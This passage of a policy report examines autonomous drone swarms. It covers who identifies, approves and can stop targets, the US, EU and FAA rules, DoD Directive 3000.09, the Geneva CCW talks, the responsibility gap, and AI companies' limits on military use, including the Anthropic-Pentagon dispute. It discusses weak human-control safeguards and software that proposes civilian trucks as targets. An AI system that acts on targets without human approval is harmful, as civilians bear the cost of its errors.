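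Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* commented in general terms that a drone able to redistribute tasks across a team without human intervention would be valuable. A week later, InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), which traces its story to Defence Blog, reported as fact that the software had redistributed targets between the drones in flight with no human involvement.

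Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes a case in which the operator defined the targets and the software coordinated timing and formation. When one Hornet received a new target location, the software replanned its route, taking newly reported threats into account. This rerouting didn't involve the aircraft deciding among themselves which of them should do what.

Some drone groups used in combat can decide among themselves which drone goes first, but only after a person has chosen the target. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a group of three drones run by software from the company Swarmer. One operator finds a target with a scout drone, and the other two drones then act automatically.

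A group can also operate without people even though its members decide nothing themselves. In a demonstration by the US company Fortem, one central system directed five drones that intercepted five others. Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system* reports the company's statement that the system planned and coordinated everything without human involvement. The interceptors depended on that system for their plan, whereas each of the Indian drones held the whole plan.

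Marketing often obscures these differences. Palladyne AI's *From Remote Control to Collaborative Swarm* counts more than two dozen companies that have recently used "swarm" or similar terms, and finds that many of the claims refer to flying in formation, coordinating waypoints or avoiding collisions. Palladyne sells drone software and benefits from a strict definition of the word, but the six systems in the table support its complaint, since only the Indian drones divided the work among themselves.

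### Identifying the object and approving the action

On a farm in Maryland, an operator marked five points on a picture of a working Cold War British tank, taken by the lead drone's camera. The operator then lifted a protective cover and pressed one button, and five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives flew the last 200 metres on their own. This account comes from InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the eyewitness report by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson.

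Auterion (2026) describes the same division in a live test in Florida in January. One operator assigned the objectives and authorised the action, while software handled navigation, formation, guidance and keeping three drones apart. *How Auterion's Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* (Kirkendall, 2025) reports that soldiers at a US Army exercise in Hawaii also marked the objects themselves before the drones continued alone. The soldiers had no experience as pilots and learned to operate the group within two hours. Two hours may be enough to learn the controls, but it is little evidence of how well someone can tell one vehicle from another on a small screen. If the operator misreads the lead drone's picture, every drone goes to the wrong place.

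In other trials, software proposes a target and a person confirms it. In one that the Pentagon ran in June 2026 under its Swarm Forge programme, drones from several companies had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed white civilian pickup trucks parked outside the permitted area, and the commanders rejected the proposals. An official told Bloomberg that the software was probably relying on earlier training, in which it had learned to recognise white pickups of another make in a desert.

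Human approval worked in that case, but it should not have been the first safeguard. The trucks were outside the area, so if the positions were accurate, a filter that checked each proposal's position against the boundary could have blocked those proposals before they reached a commander. Commanders would then have had fewer proposals to judge and more time to catch a civilian truck inside the boundary.

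Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a demonstration in Sweden in which a person pressed a start button and a single drone then found several vehicles, ranked them and acted against the highest-ranked one. It did not need radio contact or wait for a person. People had set the mission parameters beforehand, and the headline of Amir's (2026) *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* mentions a map drawn by a person.

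In this design, a person exercises judgement before take-off by choosing the area, the kinds of vehicle and how to rank them. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), on a separate Swedish test, explains that the software ranks what it sees with a weighted score whose criteria can change between missions. The person who sets the weights can't know who will have entered the area by the time the drone arrives.

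Scaleout tested the full system on one drone, which made the choice itself, and calls distribution across several drones the next step. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video from a separate Swedish programme that did use a group. The video showed only ten small drones taking off and sending pictures to operators on the ground.

The labels for human control are used as loosely as the word "swarm". Shield AI writes that its operators were "on the loop" throughout, but also that the decision to engage remained with them. In later tests in Spain, according to a company press release, the aircraft began its final manoeuvre only on the operator's command (Shield AI, 2026). The Pentagon official also used "on the loop" for trials in which a commander confirmed each choice. If the drone had to wait for that confirmation, the commander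 was in the loop by the usual definition. The Swedish standby pilot, who could only interrupt, was on the loop. DiNapoli's objection to these terms applies here, because a reader who saw only the label would think the American and Swedish arrangements were the same.

The approval step is also easier to remove than a mechanical lock. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that a human commander currently always checks a target the software selects, but that the technology can already carry out the whole process without a human. He considers it a political decision whether to use it that way. The safeguard therefore depends on the operator's orders and how the software is configured.

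### Stopping the drones after they have started

The published accounts are least clear about who can stop the drones once they are on their way. In Maryland, the drones took control when the operator pressed the button, and the report mentions no way to call them back. At 20 metres per second, they would cover 200 metres in ten seconds, so even an operator who could call them back would have little time to notice a mistake, and the main chance to prevent one is before pressing the button.

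The Swedish pilot had more time, since the whole mission took a little over five minutes. But the drone was designed to finish without a radio link, and a standby pilot can't take over without one. Ukraine's cargo operators also need a radio link to take over, which the ministry describes as protected against jamming. Losing it would matter less for them because their drones are carrying supplies to a place that a person chose.

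The Novosibirsk drones need no link after the operator presses start. Andrei Vlasenko, who leads the project, said they store the task on board and bring their pictures home if they can't send them. A drone that recognises a person can tell the others to end the search and return to base.

That is a real decision for a group to make by itself, and a false alarm could trigger it. Each drone takes a picture every second, so four drones take 4,800 pictures in a 20-minute search. If the software wrongly detects a person in one picture in 10,000, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false sighting during the search is 38%. Over the flooded district, where many people may need help, even a correct sighting would be a poor reason to send all the drones home. The drone that made the sighting could instead send its picture to the operator, and the others could keep searching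 until the operator has looked at it.

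## Rules and responsibility

An operator who can handle eight drones at once may still not be legally allowed to. Aviation law developed around the assumption of one pilot for each aircraft, and a single pilot usually needs special permission to control a group.

### One pilot for several drones

The main US rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), known as Part 107, forbid anyone to act as remote pilot or observer for more than one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this limit if the applicant shows that the flights will be safe, which is how companies put on light shows with hundreds of drones. The Las Vegas police also needed the FAA's permission for one pilot to look after four drones.

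Part 107 makes the remote pilot directly responsible for the flight. The pilot must be able to direct the drone and must make sure that it won't be an undue hazard to other people or aircraft if control fails for any reason. With a group, the pilot is therefore responsible for routes the drones chose themselves and for their lost-link behaviour, even if somebody else programmed it.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal put the main responsibility on the company or agency that runs the flights, which would appoint an operations supervisor to answer for safety and flight coordinators to watch the aircraft and step in when necessary. This suits a group of drones better, because an organisation can answer for how many drones it gives one person to supervise, whereas that person can hardly answer for every turn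 the drones make.

The European Union's Regulation 2019/947 sorts flights by risk. Flights in the "open" category need no authorisation, but the pilot has to keep the drone in sight and under control, and the drone may not drop anything. The parcel drones over the flooded district would fall into the "specific" category, where the operator normally has to assess the risks and obtain an authorisation. Some of the ready-made risk assessments published by the EU's aviation safety agency allow only one drone per pilot, so an operator that wants one pilot to fly all eight has to do its own assessment.

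The regulation calls an operation autonomous if the remote pilot can't intervene. For such flights, the operator has to make sure that somebody holds each of the pilot's duties in every phase. A group under a veto doesn't count as autonomous, because the pilot could intervene. But the pilots who supervised 15 simulated drones had largely lost track of which ones had stopped and why, so a pilot who is formally able to intervene may not be able to do so in practice.

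The EU rules exclude search and rescue, firefighting and police flights by public authorities, unless a country chooses to include them, so national rules decide how many drones a fire officer may supervise. A private company delivering parcels would not be exempt.

### What US policy asks of armed systems

The main US policy on armed systems that choose their own targets is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises the current version, from January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as unarmed search drones.

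The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. A US government paper from 2018 explains that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. Judgement does not require hands-on control, so a commander can decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon and then leave the choice of individual targets to the software.

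Other requirements are more concrete, and they have consequences for a group that shares out its own tasks.

| The directive's requirement | What it would mean for a group |
|---|---|
| Keep to the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator | A vehicle that takes over a task also takes over its limits, and a vehicle without a radio link has to stop because it can't ask |
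| Work as expected against adversaries who adapt | Tests have to include jamming and false messages as well as lost vehicles |
| Go through testing again after a change such as one caused by machine learning | Vehicles can't simply update their own rules during a mission |
| Have controls that trained operators readily understand | The display has to show which vehicle holds which task, and when that changed |

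Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress must now receive notice of any waiver.

Critics have long objected to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The word's flexibility is useful because a rule that suited a missile defence system would not suit a patrol in a town. But an outsider can't easily tell when a commander has broken such a flexible rule.

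The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year afterwards. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *Смерть от тысячи порезов* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report.

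Other Pentagon documents point towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages moving from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

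Some in Congress want to put parts of the policy into law, which would make them harder to drop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement. The bill doesn't define "appropriate human judgement" either, so the meaning of the phrase would remain disputed even if it became law. The full Senate had not yet voted on the bill when the article was published.

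### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference.

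In early September 2026, an expert group agreed on a non-binding list of elements for a future set of rules, which was weaker than the draft. According to the Washington Post's sources, as reported by RTVI, US and Russian diplomats spent the last day removing several safeguards. They cut the requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably", a clause on ethics, and a provision that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The final list still called for human judgement and control, but it no longer included the target check, which would have given commanders a specific instruction.

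The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to the early hours of November 21 and gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The group will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, A News reports. The decision creates no new restrictions.

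About 100 states wanted binding rules for autonomous weapons on a short timetable, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed treaty negotiations. Support has grown since 2021, when Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law to ban and restrict such weapons. Supporters argue that binding safeguards are needed to keep meaningful human control. Some add that existing law puts duties on states and people, not machines, and so may leave nobody accountable for what a machine does.

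The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. The United States and Russia say existing law is enough (Al-Monitor, 2026), and India and Turkey are among the states that agree (Le Poidevin, Reuters, September). Opponents of a treaty also want flexibility. The US government has argued since 2018 that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and harm fewer civilians.

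That argument depends on how well the software recognises what it sees. In the Pentagon's own trial in June, some drones proposed civilian pickup trucks as targets. Mature systems might still be more accurate, but that prospect isn't a reason to drop the human check before a system has reached that accuracy. A rule requiring such accuracy would also be compatible with the US position, since it would stop only the systems that fell short.

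The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricts the rest. It argues that an army can't reliably protect civilians when it uses a weapon whose effects it can't predict or limit. This position leaves a gap for groups of vehicles. Drones that each follow sensible rules can together block a helicopter route, so a test of predictability would have to cover the whole group as well as each vehicle.

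Campaigners ask for similar prohibitions and put more weight on accountability. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban systems that target people or that people can't meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition, lists unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability among the dangers. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, who expects such weapons to spread to criminals and other private groups. A treaty between states would not bind those groups directly, but it could make the weapons harder to buy.

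States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the consensus process. Governments agreed the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, and Human Rights Watch has recommended the same route here. The drawback is that the largest military powers can stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the landmine treaty. A treaty without them would cover few of the vehicles most likely to operate in large groups, though it could still set a standard that others press them to meet.

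### Whose judgement, and when

All sides in Geneva accept that the existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises the law's three main requirements: distinguishing civilians from fighters, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm, and taking feasible precautions. Each is harder to apply to a group of vehicles than to one vehicle with one operator.

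**Distinction.** Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. In the earlier classifier example, only 9% of alarms were correct, so an alarm leaves plenty of doubt even if several vehicles running the same software agree.

**Proportionality.** Attackers must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. This comparison applies to the attack as a whole rather than to each vehicle. If lost messages lead two vehicles to take on the same task, the second may add harm but almost no advantage, yet software that checks each vehicle separately would approve both.

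**Precaution.** The protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. In a group, the vehicle that has seen the evidence may not be the one about to attack, and the radio link between them may be down.

Reassignment makes it hard to say who made these judgements. Suppose the operator covering the flooded district approves a parcel drop at 10:00, after seeing a picture of one person on the school roof. At 10:04 the drone carrying the parcel reports a failing battery, and the group reassigns the delivery to another drone. At 10:09 the second drone drops its own parcel and injures a child who has climbed onto the roof in the meantime.

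| Decision | Who or what made it | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Any free parcel drone may take over a delivery | The engineer who wrote the bidding rules, months earlier | Nothing about this roof |
| A drop on the school roof is safe | The operator, at 10:00 | One person on the roof |
| This drone should make the delivery | The group, at 10:04 | Positions, batteries and scores |
| The drop can go ahead | The drone's software, at 10:09 | Its own camera picture, if it checked |

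A person or a machine decided every step, but nobody judged whether a drop was safe at 10:09. The operator had given approval, although it was out of date by then.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the same problem with armed drones. A commander approves a group of drones to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the approval still covers individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation, or whether the commander would answer for an unlawful attack on them. The Pentagon's examples of a target group all refer to a "particular" flight, formation or flotilla, but don't settle what happens when the group breaks up.

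Designers can reduce the problem by tying each approval to an object, a place, a set of conditions and an expiry time, rather than to a particular vehicle. The group can then hand the task to another vehicle without changing what the person approved. Any other change would need a new approval, and a vehicle that can't ask for one would have to stop, as the US directive already requires when a system can't keep to the commander's intentions.

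For each action, the group should also record the approval it relied on, the vehicle that held the task and the information that vehicle had. Without this record, investigators may have only the drones' final positions and eight slightly different task lists. The record would also show if nobody had made a necessary judgement, though it couldn't make up for the omission.

### The responsibility gap

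The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* in 2007. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a weapon kills people wrongfully, it must be possible to hold somebody responsible.
2. People are responsible only for outcomes that they could control or foresee.
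3. Neither the commander nor the programmer can control or foresee which target an autonomous weapon will choose.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because blame and punishment have no meaning for it.
5. So nobody is responsible, and armies should not use such weapons.

Few people dispute that somebody should answer for wrongful deaths, or that present-day machines can't be held responsible. People mostly disagree about whether commanders and programmers have enough control and foresight to be held responsible.

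The usual reply is that commanders know enough to be held responsible. A commander may not know which target the group will choose, but does know that it will choose one, and where and for how long it will operate. Sending a poorly understood system into a street full of civilians is a reckless decision. People are often held responsible for risks of this kind, as the owner of a dangerous dog is even though they can't predict whom it will bite.

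A person can also take responsibility for a mistake that began with other people's information. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, and Ramos authorised them to fire, but the shots went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. The case shows that good sensors and human judgement can fail together. Ramos accepts that AI might have spotted the contradiction, but opposes letting machines make the final decision in close combat, where recognising an object isn't enough to understand what a person intends.

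Ramos had approved that particular action, while a commander who releases an autonomous group may have approved only an area and a time limit. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the kind of responsibility in question.

- **The state.** A state answers for violations by its armed forces, and can owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime. An autonomous weapon in the hands of its soldiers doesn't change this, so there is little gap in law, although victims may struggle to enforce a claim.
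- **The commander.** Commanders answer for unlawful orders and for using a weapon they know to be indiscriminate. A separate doctrine holds them responsible for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but it fits badly here because a machine can't commit a crime.
- **The developer.** Developers can face claims for defective products. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects military contractors that followed precise government specifications and warned of known dangers, so this route is narrow.

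Criminal law still has a gap, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If the commander, the operator and the developer all took reasonable care and the vehicles still attacked civilians, a court might find nobody guilty. Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that the same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions. Sparrow's supporters answer that the missile failed to hit the target a person chose, while the autonomous weapon worked as designed and chose the target itself.

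The reply seems right that someone can nearly always answer for the decision to deploy. It is less convincing about who answers for a particular death, especially when the group's tasks have changed several times since a person last checked it. Governments can narrow that gap by deciding in advance who is responsible, as civil aviation law does when it names the pilot or the operator before take-off. An officer named in this way would need the power to refuse the mission, limit its area and time, and stop it, to avoid being blamed for events they could not control.

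### Limits set by AI companies

Companies that supply AI models can restrict their use by contract, even when the use is lawful. In January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

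On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar Pentagon contractors from working with it. The June memorandum also calls for the use of more than one supplier, which would give the military less reason to accept any one company's limits. Small Wars Journal (2026) expects this change to reshape procurement.

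Other companies have chosen looser limits. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that accepted all lawful uses but ruled out having its models independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends heavily on what the policy requires, so the wording of Directive 3000.09 matters to companies as well as commanders.

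Even Anthropic's stricter limit covers only part of the process. According to RTVI's summary of a Washington Post report, the US military used the company's chatbot to identify almost a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Mother Jones reported in November that the Pentagon was using Claude in that war. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover this kind of targeting if a person approves each target. But a person who has to check hundreds of suggestions in a day faces the same pressure as an operator with a hundred drones, and may approve many after a glance.

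Company limits do not reach every group of vehicles. A supplier can refuse a contract or withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers. It has much less control over a model that anyone can download, such as the small Qwen model that commanded two real drones in Park and colleagues' tests. It has no control over an auction algorithm that engineers published in 2009.
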